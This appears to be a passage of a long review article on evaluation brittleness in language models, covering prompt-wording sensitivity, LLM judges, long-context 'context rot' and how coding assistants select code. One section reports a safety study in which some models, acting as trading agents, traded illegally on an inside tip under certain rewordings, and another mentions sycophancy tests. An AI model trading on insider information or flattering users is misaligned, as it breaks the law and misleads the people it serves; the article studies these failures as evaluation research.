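Hua and colleagues tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen2, Gemma 2 and Ministral) and three small commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). The researchers used three multiple-choice benchmarks and three open-ended ones, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions, the option labels or the requested form of the reply, but not the question. The models always output their most probable token. The researchers scored the replies in the usual way, then scored them again by having Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each reply matched the reference answer, given the question.

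On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under likelihood scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, its accuracy averaged 90.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The article's text also gives a range of 0.17 for the judged scores, but 12 scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 can't differ by more than about 0.025. The intended figure may have been 0.017.

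The low end of the first range, 25%, is what guessing among four options would score. The standard deviation of 0.28 is so large that the scores must have bunched towards the two ends of the range. Likelihood scoring seems to have worked under some templates and fallen to the level of guessing under others. It may have failed on the four of the 12 templates that number the options instead of lettering them.

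The judge also made the order of the models steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of templates.

| Benchmark | Usual scoring | Model judge, same models | Model judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
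| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the usual scoring covers only the four open-weight models, so the middle column is the fair comparison. With four models, swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.8. The 0.92 on ARC-Challenge therefore means most pairs of templates ranked the models in the same or nearly the same order, while the 0.50 on GPQA means the order still changed a good deal. The rise to 0.90 in the last column probably reflects the three commercial models, which are easier to tell apart from the small models than the small models are from each other.

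Switching to a judge reduced the standard deviation for the 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.141 to 0.018, so newer training doesn't explain the improvement. The reduction also suggests that some early measurements of sensitivity were inflated too.

Good scoring does not have to involve a language model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the usual scoring program simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. Its rankings were as steady as the language-model judge's. The problem seems to be crude rules rather than rule-based scoring in general.

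These results cover a narrow kind of rewording. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the templates only add a line such as "Showcase your insight by addressing the upcoming question" before the unchanged question. None of the templates was meant to imitate typos or a customer's own phrasing. The results are therefore good evidence about a developer's choice of template, but much weaker evidence about the shop's customers.

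The argument also applies less well to products than to benchmarks. The shop's output parser is itself a rigid matcher. If a new line in the template leads the assistant to write "refund approved" when the parser accepts only "start a return", a judge would mark the answer correct, but the customer would still not get her return. The shop has to fix this failure even if a benchmark builder could call it a scoring artefact.

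### A steady average can hide unsteady answers

Hua and colleagues measured the spread of average scores, in which flips in opposite directions cancel out. Let pᵢ again be the share of wordings under which a model gets question i right, and let n be the number of questions. If different questions flip independently, the standard deviation of the accuracy across wordings is

√(mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / n).

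A model might always answer 850 of a test's 1,000 questions correctly, always answer 50 incorrectly, and answer each of the other 100 correctly in half of the wordings. Its accuracy would then average 90%. If pᵢ is the share of wordings in which it answers question i correctly, the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) is 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025, so the standard deviation of its accuracy is √(0.025 / 1,000) = 0.005. Gemma 2 has the same average and standard deviation on ARC-Challenge, which has a similar number of questions. A model's accuracy can therefore have a standard deviation of half a percentage point even if it answers one question in ten correctly in only half of the wordings.

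The two sides of the dispute could be describing the same model. By Romanou and colleagues' measure, wording would account for 28% of the variance in this example (0.025 / 0.09), while Hua and colleagues would report the same model as stable.

Their own human check gives some idea of how often individual answers flip. They sampled 50 questions from each benchmark, collected one model's answers under all 12 templates, and had three students mark them. The share of questions on which the verdict was the same under every template was:

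- 88% on SimpleQA, 68% on MATH and 66% on NarrativeQA, all for GPT-4.1-mini
- 86% on ARC-Challenge, 80% on OpenbookQA and 52% on GPQA, all for Gemma 2

Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that templates hardly matter. But on GPQA, Gemma 2 got 24 of the 50 questions right under some templates and wrong under others, and since people marked the answers, neither likelihood scoring nor a matching rule can be responsible. The figures for the other benchmarks may overstate the models' consistency, because a question that a model gets wrong all 12 times also counts as agreement. But the measure is also strict, since one verdict that differs from the other 11 counts as disagreement. Fleiss's kappa, a less strict measure that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67 between templates on GPQA. So the verdicts usually agreed even there, but that is little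 reassurance to someone who relies on a single answer.

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, call this pattern prompt multiplicity. They tested 16 open-weight models on eight benchmarks of factual knowledge and counted the questions on which at least two versions of the prompt produced different answers. On Med-HALT, a set of medical multiple-choice questions, the versions differed only in the order of the options. Llama-2-13B-Chat scored 34.8% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, yet its answer changed on 60.5% of the questions. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 34.6%, but its answer changed on 31.0%.

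These two models have the same accuracy but need different remedies. Asking the same question in several ways can expose a model that is guessing, but catching a model that gives the same wrong answer each time requires someone to check it against an outside source. Ganesh and colleagues found mostly inconsistent errors on Med-HALT and mostly consistent ones on TruthfulQA.

The scoring objection partly applies to this study, since Ganesh and colleagues chose each model's answer by perplexity, and likelihood scoring disrupted some of Hua and colleagues' models much more than others. The models are also old, and their accuracy was so low that many of the answers must have been guesses. The share of questions with a changed answer can only grow as researchers add more versions of the prompt. The 60.5% is therefore a poor guide to current models, but the finding that individual answers changed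 while the average stayed steady doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Sensitivity can also start outside the model. In a further experiment, Ganesh and colleagues added a retriever. The models made fewer errors overall, but some errors that had been consistent became inconsistent. The retriever matched passages by their words, so a paraphrase could bring up a different document. The retrieved documents changed most often for the questions whose answers varied. In the shop, "send back" and "return" might bring up different help pages. A test of the whole assistant would then show sensitivity to wording even if the model treated both phrasings identically, and a test of the model with fixed passages would not detect it.

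### How far the objection reaches *Brittlebench*

In their multiple-choice tests, Romanou and colleagues used a fixed system instruction that let each model reason freely and then told it to put its chosen letter inside an answer tag. A filter extracted only that letter. Because this method doesn't use likelihood scoring, the first half of the objection doesn't apply to their results.

The second half does partly apply, because a correct answer outside the tag received no credit. That would explain the damage from quotation marks, and also why a persona reduced Llama 3.1 8B's score to 16.2% when the prompt included worked examples.

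This explanation is less convincing for the strongest models. Claude Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher than normal with extra spaces or line breaks around the prompt, even though such padding should be among the changes most likely to distract a model from the answer tag. Its score fell most with runs of spaces within the text (6.5 points), deleted function words (4.6) and typos (4.3). These changes make the question harder to read but don't affect the instruction about the tag, so the losses seem to come from real mistakes. Counting the replies that the filter could not read would show how much of each model's loss comes from scoring.

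The programming results are safer still, since broken code fails however lenient the marker is.

### The judge has a prompt too

Replacing the rules with a judge may bring back some of the sensitivity it was meant to remove. The results of Hua and colleagues show a small sign of this. They repeated the ARC-Challenge scoring with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and got nearly the same figures for six of the seven models. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.005 with the GPT judge and 0.020 when Gemini judged itself. If both judges marked the same answers, as seems likely, the extra spread came from the judging.

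In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested the judges themselves. They gave 25 models 880 items from four tasks: deciding whether a statement is accurate, rating the coherence of a summary from one to five, picking the more relevant of two passages, and picking the better of two responses. Each item came with two wordings of the instruction, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?". They also ran each wording a second time to see how often a judge disagreed with itself when nothing had changed, then subtracted the agreement between repeats from the agreement between wordings.

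The subtraction has a simple meaning. Suppose a judge returns verdict k with probability pₖ under one wording and qₖ under the other. Two verdicts under different wordings agree with probability Σ pₖqₖ. Two verdicts under the same wording agree with probability Σ pₖ² or Σ qₖ², depending on the wording. The difference between the first quantity and the average of the other two is

Σ pₖqₖ − ½(Σ pₖ² + Σ qₖ²) = −½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)².

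If a judge answers "yes" 90% of the time under one wording and 70% under the other, the result is −½(0.04 + 0.04) = −0.04. The expected value is never positive, and it is zero only when the wording does not change the probabilities. Its size is therefore what matters, since showing only that it is below zero proves little.

Averaged over the judges with usable results, the difference was −0.181 for coherence, −0.057 for factual accuracy, −0.045 for the better response and −0.034 for relevance. The coherence figure means that rewording the instruction changed about 18 more ratings in a hundred than repeating it did. Judges from the same company tend to have similar weaknesses, and once Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for this, only the effects on coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded 0.02, their threshold for practical importance. Many of the changed coherence ratings moved by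 a single point, and the effect shrank to −0.074 when the researchers reduced the five-point scale to "high" and "low".

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark, in which the correct candidate always came first and one template reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no". They rebuilt it from human-labelled data, but nobody has independently checked that the paired instructions call for the same judgement. A judge could reasonably apply slightly different standards when asked whether an answer is "factually correct" and whether it is "accurate".

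The findings don't overturn Hua and colleagues' main result, at least for multiple-choice questions. Their judge was given a reference answer, which makes its job easier than any of the four tasks in *JudgeSense*. They also kept the wording of its instructions fixed within each benchmark, so a change in that wording can't have caused differences between templates. The judge's verdicts agreed closely with the students' on ARC-Challenge, with a kappa of 0.98, but less closely on NarrativeQA, with a kappa of 0.67. The danger is greater without a reference answer. If the shop has a model rate its assistant's replies for helpfulness on a five-point scale, rewording the rating instruction could shift the scores even though the assistant hasn't changed.

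A judge's consistency can also depend on the software around it. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through a direct call and through an agent harness that sent it items in batches of fifty. In the harness, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684 for identical prompts and from 0.792 to 0.560 across different wordings. The gap between the two, which measures the effect of rewording, shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, so the judge looked less sensitive to wording only because it had become less reliable in general.

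### Whether people are any steadier

Some variation may be a reasonable response to an unclear task, in which case people should vary too. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, gave the same reworded instructions to five open-weight models and to paid annotators. The annotators rated how offensive a text was or named the emotion in it. Each task had ten versions of the instructions. Ten people annotated each text under each version, and nobody saw more than one version of a task. The models answered each item 100 times.

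Li and colleagues then compared the answers under each new version with those under the original, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. It averaged 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models. The higher average doesn't show that people were more sensitive, because ten people give a much rougher picture of a distribution than 100 samples do, and two groups of ten would differ somewhat even with identical instructions.

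A more useful comparison is how much the divergence varied across versions. Its standard deviation was 0.03 for people and 0.14 for models. For example, adding "or" to the list of offensiveness labels moved Mixtral-8x7B's answers by 0.10, and reversing the list moved them by 0.48. The same changes moved people's answers by 0.31 and 0.32. People's answers shifted by about the same amount whichever way the instructions changed, while some changes affected the models much more than others.

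The new instructions did shift the human answers by a statistically detectable amount in 8 of 18 comparisons. Most of those versions replaced the labels, added definitions or requested a confidence score, which arguably changes the task. But reversing the order of the labels also detectably changed the offensiveness ratings, and misspelling the labels detectably changed the answers on the emotion task. Some of the weaker effects may not be real, because the statistical test treats all answers as independent even though each person labelled about 20 texts. Requiring answers never to change is therefore probably too strict a standard for subjective tasks, but human sensitivity doesn't excuse a model that changes its answers because the labels are in reverse order.

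### Tests of safety and values

Many tests of safety and values have no answer key, so a grader can't decide that two replies are both correct. Researchers have to compare how the model behaves under different wordings instead, and the comparison is valid only if those wordings pose the same problem.

*Minor Wording Changes Produce Major Shifts in AI Behavior*, an experiment by the Aithos Foundation, uses a scenario that Scheurer and colleagues published in 2024. A model works as a trading agent for a company in financial trouble, receives an inside tip about a merger, and has to decide whether to trade on it. Aithos wrote 36 versions of the scenario, changing names, sentences, punctuation or the entire text, and ran each 300 times on seven models. GPT-5, GPT-OSS-120B and Claude Sonnet 4 refused to trade in every version. DeepSeek-V3.1, Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Small 3.2 and Qwen3-235B traded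 illegally in some versions. Llama's rate of illegal trading differed by 88.7 percentage points between the least and most permissive versions.

Changing only the company's name had a large effect on Llama. The model made the illegal trade in 43.0% of runs for "Meridian Partners", 53.0% for "Granite Capital", 77.3% for "WhiteStone Inc" and 88.3% for "Phoenix Asset Management". With 300 runs per name, the standard error of each rate is at most 3 points, so chance can't explain the differences. Scoring is also an unlikely explanation, because the outcome is an action rather than a phrase.

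Changing a company's name barely alters a prompt's meaning, but it is less clear that the full rewrites preserve it. In the published example, "a reliable source" becomes "a contact", a surprise merger becomes a major acquisition "tomorrow", and the loss on the shares grows from 7% to 8%. Romanou and colleagues treat two texts as equivalent if they have the same expected answer, and these do, because insider trading is illegal in both. But the reliability of the tip and the time pressure could affect how tempting the trade is, and a person might respond to them too. The 88.7-point spread therefore mixes sensitivity to wording with sensitivity to circumstances, so the 45-point spread between company names is a clearer measure of sensitivity to wording.

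All four models also broke the law more often in the original scenario than on average across the new versions. The Aithos write-up suggests that the original may contain cues that the rewrites removed, or that the models may have imitated the published paper because it was in their training data. If they did imitate the paper, a well-known test scenario is a poor baseline for measuring the effect of rewording.

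A smaller project in 2026 had much less clear results. Participants in an AI safety training programme spent five days testing 14 models for honesty, attempts at persuasion, and sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear. They used only two or three basic prompts per test, with 26 variations written by GPT-4o-mini. They ran each original prompt 20 times and each variation four times, and used models to score the replies. The size of the effect did not vary consistently with the models' capability or the type of change. In the sycophancy test, almost all the models varied more between wordings than between repeats of the same prompt, but this was less clear in the other two tests. Only hypothetical framing had an effect in a consistent direction. It raised sycophancy scores, especially in weaker models. However, asking a question hypothetically is arguably a different request,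 and so few prompts provide little evidence about the usual size of the effect.

*Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (Kamal, Patwary and colleagues, 2026) compared questions that have a correct answer with questions about opinions. The study used Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, three sets of factual questions and three questionnaires on politics and values, including the World Values Survey. For each question and type of prompt change, it measured consistency as the share of versions in which the model gave its most frequent answer. If a model answered "agree" in four versions out of five, its consistency was 0.8. The models always output their most probable token.

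| Type of change | Factual questions | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the options | 0.485 | 0.328 |
| Layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Labels of the options | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Logically equivalent wording | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Average | 0.849 | 0.787 |

Answers to opinion questions were less consistent throughout, though with synonyms the difference was negligible. The 0.485 in the first row looks suspicious. A model's most frequent answer must occur at least as often as the correct one, so average consistency can't be lower than average accuracy. The models would therefore have gotten fewer than half of the factual questions right once the options were moved. But the small models from the same four families that Hua and colleagues tested scored between 83% and 90% on ARC-Challenge, one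 of the three factual sets.

A scoring artefact could produce such a figure if the program compared letters instead of the options behind them, because a model that kept choosing the same option would look inconsistent whenever that option moved from B to C. Kamal and colleagues describe converting substitute labels back to the original letters and tracking the correct answer when they shuffled the options, but an opinion question has no correct answer to track. Leaving out the first row raises the averages to 0.910 and 0.863 and narrows the gap from 6.2 to 4.6 points. The remaining gap matters when inferring political views from a questionnaire, because a few changed answers can change a model's measured political position.

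### Average scores and individual cases

The main question in this dispute is whether one cares about a model's average score or its answer in an individual case. Better scoring makes averages much steadier, and an average is enough for some decisions. If the shop wants to know whether a new model handles returns better than the old one, changes in individual answers that cancel out in the average do little harm unless the two models' scores are close.

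An average is much less useful to the customer with the blender, who asks once, in her own words, and gets one decision. The shop would also want to know how many of its test questions change outcome when reworded, and which ones. These are likely to include borderline refund cases, which a stable overall score wouldn't reveal. The shop could give those cases to a person or write a clearer rule for them.

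Safety decisions can depend on a single bad wording. A model that refuses to trade on inside information under 35 wordings and trades under the 36th has a low average violation rate, but its users can rephrase a request as often as they like. The highest violation rate under any plausible wording is then more informative than the average, provided someone has checked that the wording still describes the same act.

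## Whether long inputs fail because of length or competing content

As a conversation about the blender grows longer, the kitchen shop's assistant may give worse answers even though nobody has reworded anything. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a technical report that tested 18 models, gave this effect its name.

The cause of context rot determines how the shop should test for it. If the cause is length, the developers can pad a short test with any text, such as chapters of a novel, until it is as long as a real conversation. If the cause is competing content, the padded test will pass and the product will still fail, because a novel has no returns policies to compete with the correct one. The developers would then need to add old policies, pages about similar products and real message histories, which take longer to collect. Someone would also have to check that the expected answer is still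 correct with this material added.

### Position in the input

An early explanation was a third factor, the position of the relevant information in the input. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) found that models used information at the start or end of a long input more reliably than information in the middle.

For simple questions, this effect is now small in large models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave models 20 documents, only one of which held the answer, and tested that document in five positions. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 6.8 for the very small Qwen3-1.7B. Part of the 2.1 points is probably chance, since the highest and lowest of five scores nearly always differ a little. The gaps were often larger in other languages, reaching about 6 points in Arabic for two large DeepSeek models.

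Models can still fail at harder tasks when the problem is in the middle of a long input. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports that Kimi k2.5 solved 40% of school math problems placed in the middle of an 8,000-token input, and a Qwen model solved 4%. When a second copy of the problem was added at the end, all nine models came within 4 points of their scores with the problem only at the end. The filler included solutions, presumably to other problems, so the models may have had trouble telling which problem to solve. If so, competing content was part of the cause.

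### The case for length

Chroma tried to separate length from content by keeping each question and its answer sentence fixed while adding more essays around them. But the answer sentences had been written to match common themes in those essays, so longer inputs also contained more related text.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) put the evidence for each problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and filler in between. To check whether a model could still find the evidence, they had it recite the evidence and question word for word. With essays as filler and inputs of about 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly. Its accuracy on them was still 24.2% lower than on the short versions, so finding the text was evidently not the main difficulty.

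The essays could still have distracted the model, so Du and colleagues replaced them with spaces, and then masked the filler. Masking sets the attention on chosen tokens to zero, so the model cannot use their content, but they still take up positions. The model processes the same words as in the short version, but the question comes 30,000 positions after the evidence. The table shows the percentage of problems solved without filler and the change, in percentage points, with 30,000 masked tokens.

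| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, no filler | Change | Mistral 7B, no filler | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three listed numbers | 97.0 | −50.0 | 66.0 | −34.0 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 86.1 | −19.6 | 64.5 | −15.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.8 | −21.1 | 53.8 | −11.8 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 57.3 | −50.0 | 34.8 | −7.9 |

The often-quoted figure of "at least 7.9%" comes from the smallest loss, 7.9 points, which is nearly a quarter of Mistral's original score on that task. Du and colleagues conclude that length alone hurts performance, even with nothing to distract the model.

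Commercial models were steadier, but they were tested only with spaces because masking requires access to a model's internals. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on MMLU and 7.0 on GSM8K, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 on GSM8K. The published results for Claude are hard to trust. Its MMLU score fell by 67.6 points to 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Its figures for addition and programming are also identical to the decimal, which looks like a copying error.

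Mistral's GSM8K score with 26,250 tokens of essays in the prompt rose from 35.5% to 66.7% when the model first recited the evidence and then solved the problem in a fresh, short prompt. This remedy is useful to developers, but it doesn't show whether length or competing content caused the errors, because the fresh prompt removes both.

### The case for competing content

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, starts from how a transformer divides its attention. The model gives each earlier token a score, and softmax turns these scores into shares, as it does with the scores for the next token. If the evidence has score s\* and the other tokens have scores sⱼ, the evidence's share is

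a\* = e^(s\*) / (e^(s\*) + Σ e^(sⱼ)).

The evidence's share is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. Suppose this year's returns policy is a single token with a score of 8 and nothing else is in the context. Its share is 100%. Adding last year's policy with the same score reduces that share to e⁸/(e⁸ + e⁸), or 50%.

Unrelated text matters much less per token. If 100 unrelated tokens each have a score of 0, each adds e⁰ = 1 to the sum, while each policy adds e⁸, or about 2,981. Without the old policy, this year's policy has a share of 2,981/3,081 = 96.8%. Adding the old policy lowers that to 2,981/6,062 = 49.2%. Lowering it as much with unrelated text alone would take another 2,981 tokens.

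But long inputs contain thousands of unrelated tokens. With 30,000 of them, the share of this year's policy would be only 9%, even without a rival. If its score were 15 instead of 8, its share would still be 99%. How much length alone reduces the share therefore depends on how far apart the scores are in a real model, which can't be determined from the formula.

Liu measured this on five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the river's code. The experiment compared four versions of each context:

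- Short: the statement and the question, with nothing added.
- Neutral: random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence around the statement.
- Competing: statements of the same form around it, with nouns drawn at random from a list of 51.
- Masked: filler that the model can't read, with the positions kept.

The last three were the same length and had the evidence in the same position. With neutral filler, accuracy stayed between 0.97 and 1.00 on four of the five models up to 4,000 tokens, and was at least 0.96 on Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000. With competing statements, that model's accuracy was 0.11 to 0.21 from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

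Most of the loss came from contradictions. The nouns were drawn at random, so some competing statements gave the river a different code. Liu defines the loss as the logarithm of the factor by which the correct code's probability falls compared with the short version. On Qwen2.5-1.5B at 2,048 tokens, the average loss was 0.03 with no contradiction, 1.37 with one (about a quarter of the short version's probability), and 3.45 with six or more (about 3% of it). Across the five models, the loss was 9 to 110 times as large with at least one contradiction as with none.

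Counting these as failures of the model is questionable, however. If one sentence gives the river's code as 4821 and another gives it as 7303, the context doesn't show which is right, and a person would have to guess too. Suppose a model gives one code a probability of 90% and the other 10%, and the code it rates more likely is right half the time. Its average loss is then −½(log 0.9 + log 0.1) = 1.20, not far from the measured 1.37. At 32,000 tokens, the contexts contained about 50 contradictions on average, so low accuracy is unsurprising.

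Statements that only resembled the evidence did little harm. Accuracy was still 0.97 to 1.00 in contexts of up to 2,048 tokens without a contradiction. The experiment didn't test whether this holds for longer inputs, because every context of 4,096 tokens or more contained at least one contradiction. The shop would do better to test with policies that have dates. Last year's policy would still contradict this year's, but the question would have a right answer.

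Liu also measured attention directly in 126,473 trials. The logarithm of 1/a\* explained 35% to 58% of the variance in the loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of length explained 2% to 8%. In contexts without contradictions, the logarithm of 1/a\* explained only 2% to 10%. Much of its predictive power therefore seems to come from contradictions that both draw attention away and make the answer uncertain. Liu did not test whether changing the attention would change the loss, and describes the evidence as predictive rather than causal.

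### Whether masking is a fair control

Liu found that on Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, readable neutral filler did not reduce accuracy, but masking the same filler reduced it by 46 points. If masking only added length, the masked filler should have done no more harm than the readable filler, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

The likely reason is that masking creates an input unlike anything in training. During training, a model often sees related sentences thousands of positions apart, but always with readable text between them. With masking, the evidence may be at position 50 and the question at position 30,000, with nothing in between. Liu argues that the loss comes from this gap rather than from length.

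This is a strong objection to the masking experiment, but it doesn't rule out length as a cause. Du and colleagues also put the evidence directly before the question, with 30,000 spaces in front of both, and accuracy still fell by up to 20 points for Llama and 17 for Mistral.

Long runs of spaces also evidently do more than lengthen the input. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text, 53.9% with the same text masked and 36.0% with spaces. This fits the damage that padding did in *Brittlebench*. Liu has no MMLU results with readable text beyond 4,096 tokens, so it's unclear how much of the loss at 30,000 tokens comes from the gap.

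The two experiments also test different abilities. Copying a four-digit code only requires the model to find it, and Llama could usually find the evidence in long inputs even when it failed to solve the problem. Both results could be right if neutral text hardly affects a model's ability to find a fact but makes the fact harder to reason with. For the shop, having the assistant quote the returns period would then be too easy a test. The assistant should have to decide whether this customer, with this opened blender, can have a refund.

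### Tests with real passages

Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, used a matched control that changed the content of the input but not its length. They gave two small models one passage containing the answer and 19 without it. In one version, all 19 were those a search program ranked most relevant to the question. In the other, 15 came from much further down the ranking.

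Phi-2 gave exactly correct answers 52.5% of the time with the answer passage alone, 24.5% with the 19 close competitors and 30.5% when 15 of these were replaced. Weaker competition thus recovered 6 of the 28 points lost. The other 22 can't all be attributed to length, because four close competitors remained. The second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, gained 4.5 points from weaker competition with 50-word passages but nothing with 80-word ones.

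Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) give more evidence in *The First Drop of Ink* that both causes matter. They used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, kept the length fixed, and replaced some of the filler with passages that were related to the question but didn't answer it. The first few of these passages caused much of the drop in performance. In one test of Qwen2.5-7B, 58% of the total drop had occurred by the time related passages made up 10% of the filler.

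Attention may explain this. In Llama 3.1 8B, a token in a related passage received about 340 times as much attention as a token in a repeated filler sentence. If related passages make up a tenth of the filler and repeated sentences make up the rest, the related passages receive 34/(34 + 0.9), or 97%, of the attention on the filler, so adding more of them raises their share very little.

Gao and colleagues then shortened inputs of 131,000 tokens in two ways. One method removed related passages and kept about 26,000 tokens of random Wikipedia text, while the other removed the random text and kept about 26,000 tokens of related passages. Both methods improved accuracy by nearly the same amount down to 47,000 tokens. The first method did clearly better only at 27,000 tokens, where it had left almost no related passages.

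Competition alone doesn't easily explain this result. The models improved even though the second method never removed a misleading passage, and if random text takes very little attention, cutting it should hardly have helped. The factor of 340 comes from repeated sentences, so random Wikipedia passages may compete more than those did. Even so, the simplest explanation is that length itself hurts performance, at least in the two models tested, which had 7 and 8 billion parameters.

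### Larger models

Unrelated text seems to lower larger models' scores less. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) used BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts about people and objects in novels, with inputs of up to 32,000 tokens. Removing three quarters of the input, all of it from the novels, raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 19.6% to 27.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 32.5% to 42.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 gained less than 2 points.

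The same experiment illustrates a common mistake in tests of length, which is to shorten the input without checking whether the necessary facts remain. When Arjmandi cut three quarters of the input from the middle without this check, GPT-5.5's score fell from 92.1% to 30.8%. Fewer than 1% of the shortened inputs still contained all the facts, so the drop reflects missing information and isn't evidence that the model needs long inputs.

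Competing content can still mislead capable models. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) found that, with input length fixed at about 20,000 tokens, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3 lost the most accuracy when the distractors had the same format as the evidence. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 did better when the distractors used nearly identical names, so a tester can't pick the worst distractors by similarity alone.

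*GraphNIAH* (Tran and Saparov, 2026) found that neither input length nor the type of filler made much difference to models' scores. The models had to determine whether one scientific paper was connected to another through a chain of citations listed in the input. As inputs grew from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Luna's score stayed between 38% and 44%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 71% to 60%. Gemini's drop was not statistically significant, but with at most 100 questions per setting, the test could easily miss a real drop of that size.

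The number of steps in the chain mattered much more. With chains of 16 or more papers, the GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.5 models answered "no" to nearly every yes-or-no question. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 68% on multiple-choice questions, but only 14% when Tran and Saparov added the option that none of the papers was connected. With that option, it also wrote about half as much before answering. The model seems to stop searching once it can answer that it found nothing.

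### Searches that stop early

Models also stop too soon when they collect the information themselves. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four large open-weight models as they searched for answers to difficult questions. The models had context windows (the most text a model can take in) of 200,000 to 256,000 tokens. As the searches grew longer, more of them ended with the model giving up or giving a wrong answer it had expressed doubts about. This happened well before the window was full.

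On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-research questions, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's searches and 53.4% of Qwen3.5's ended in one of these two ways. Some of these searches were on questions the same model could answer, since it got them right in most of its other attempts.

Xia and colleagues used a model to label the steps at which a search was making no progress. Among searches of similar length, those with more of these steps were generally more likely to end early. Longer searches were also more likely to end early than shorter ones with a similar share of these steps. Both the length and the record of failed attempts may contribute, but a hard question could also produce a long search, many failed attempts and a wrong answer without the length or the record causing the failure.

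Changing the context gives better evidence. When the harness replaced the history with a summary each time it reached 32,000 tokens, the share of Qwen3.5's BrowseComp searches that ended early fell from 53.4% to 2.4%, and accuracy rose from 35.0% to 46.6%. Asking the model to keep searching, without changing the history, lowered the share only to 53.0%. But with summaries, the model made more than twice as many tool calls, and 38% of its searches ended with no answer. Summaries both shorten the history and remove failed attempts, so the experiment can't separate the two causes.

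The study covers only search, and it left out commercial models because their reasoning is usually hidden. The shop could check its own assistant for the same problem by starting a test from a recorded conversation in which the order lookup has already failed four times, then supplying the correct order number. A component test that starts with an empty history would miss an assistant that stops trying after repeated failures.

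## How surrounding code changes the code a model writes

Competing content is also a problem for coding assistants, which add code to existing projects. Suppose one of the kitchen shop's developers asks an assistant for a function that cancels an order but doesn't mention ownership. In the shop's existing code, the function that changes a delivery address first checks that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, while an older function that reprints invoices has no such check. A model that reads the address function will probably copy its check. If the model reads only the invoice function, it may write a function that works but lets customers cancel other people's orders.

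### How an assistant chooses what to read

A project's repository, the folder that holds all its code, is usually too large for a model to read in full, so something has to select which parts the model reads. Among the 51 projects used in *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026), the median repository had about 1.1 million tokens, and only 6% would fit in a 128,000-token context.

Many harnesses let the model choose which code to read. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that eight give the model general search commands such as grep, which lists every line containing a given string. The model picks a search term, looks at the matches, opens a file and decides what to search for next. Whatever it opens becomes part of the context.

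Other harnesses analyse the repository first. Aider, for example, records which files use functions defined in other files, then ranks the files with PageRank, an algorithm Google developed for web pages. Names mentioned in the conversation get ten times the usual weight. Aider then adds material to the prompt in order of rank until it reaches a token limit.

A harness can also build an index that represents the meaning of each piece of code as a list of numbers, then retrieve the pieces closest in meaning to the request. *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (2026) compared such an index with a helper agent that searched by grep in its own context and returned a condensed result. Answers were correct for 65.2% of questions with the index and 46.2% with the helper. The test covered only questions about code, and writing code may need different material.

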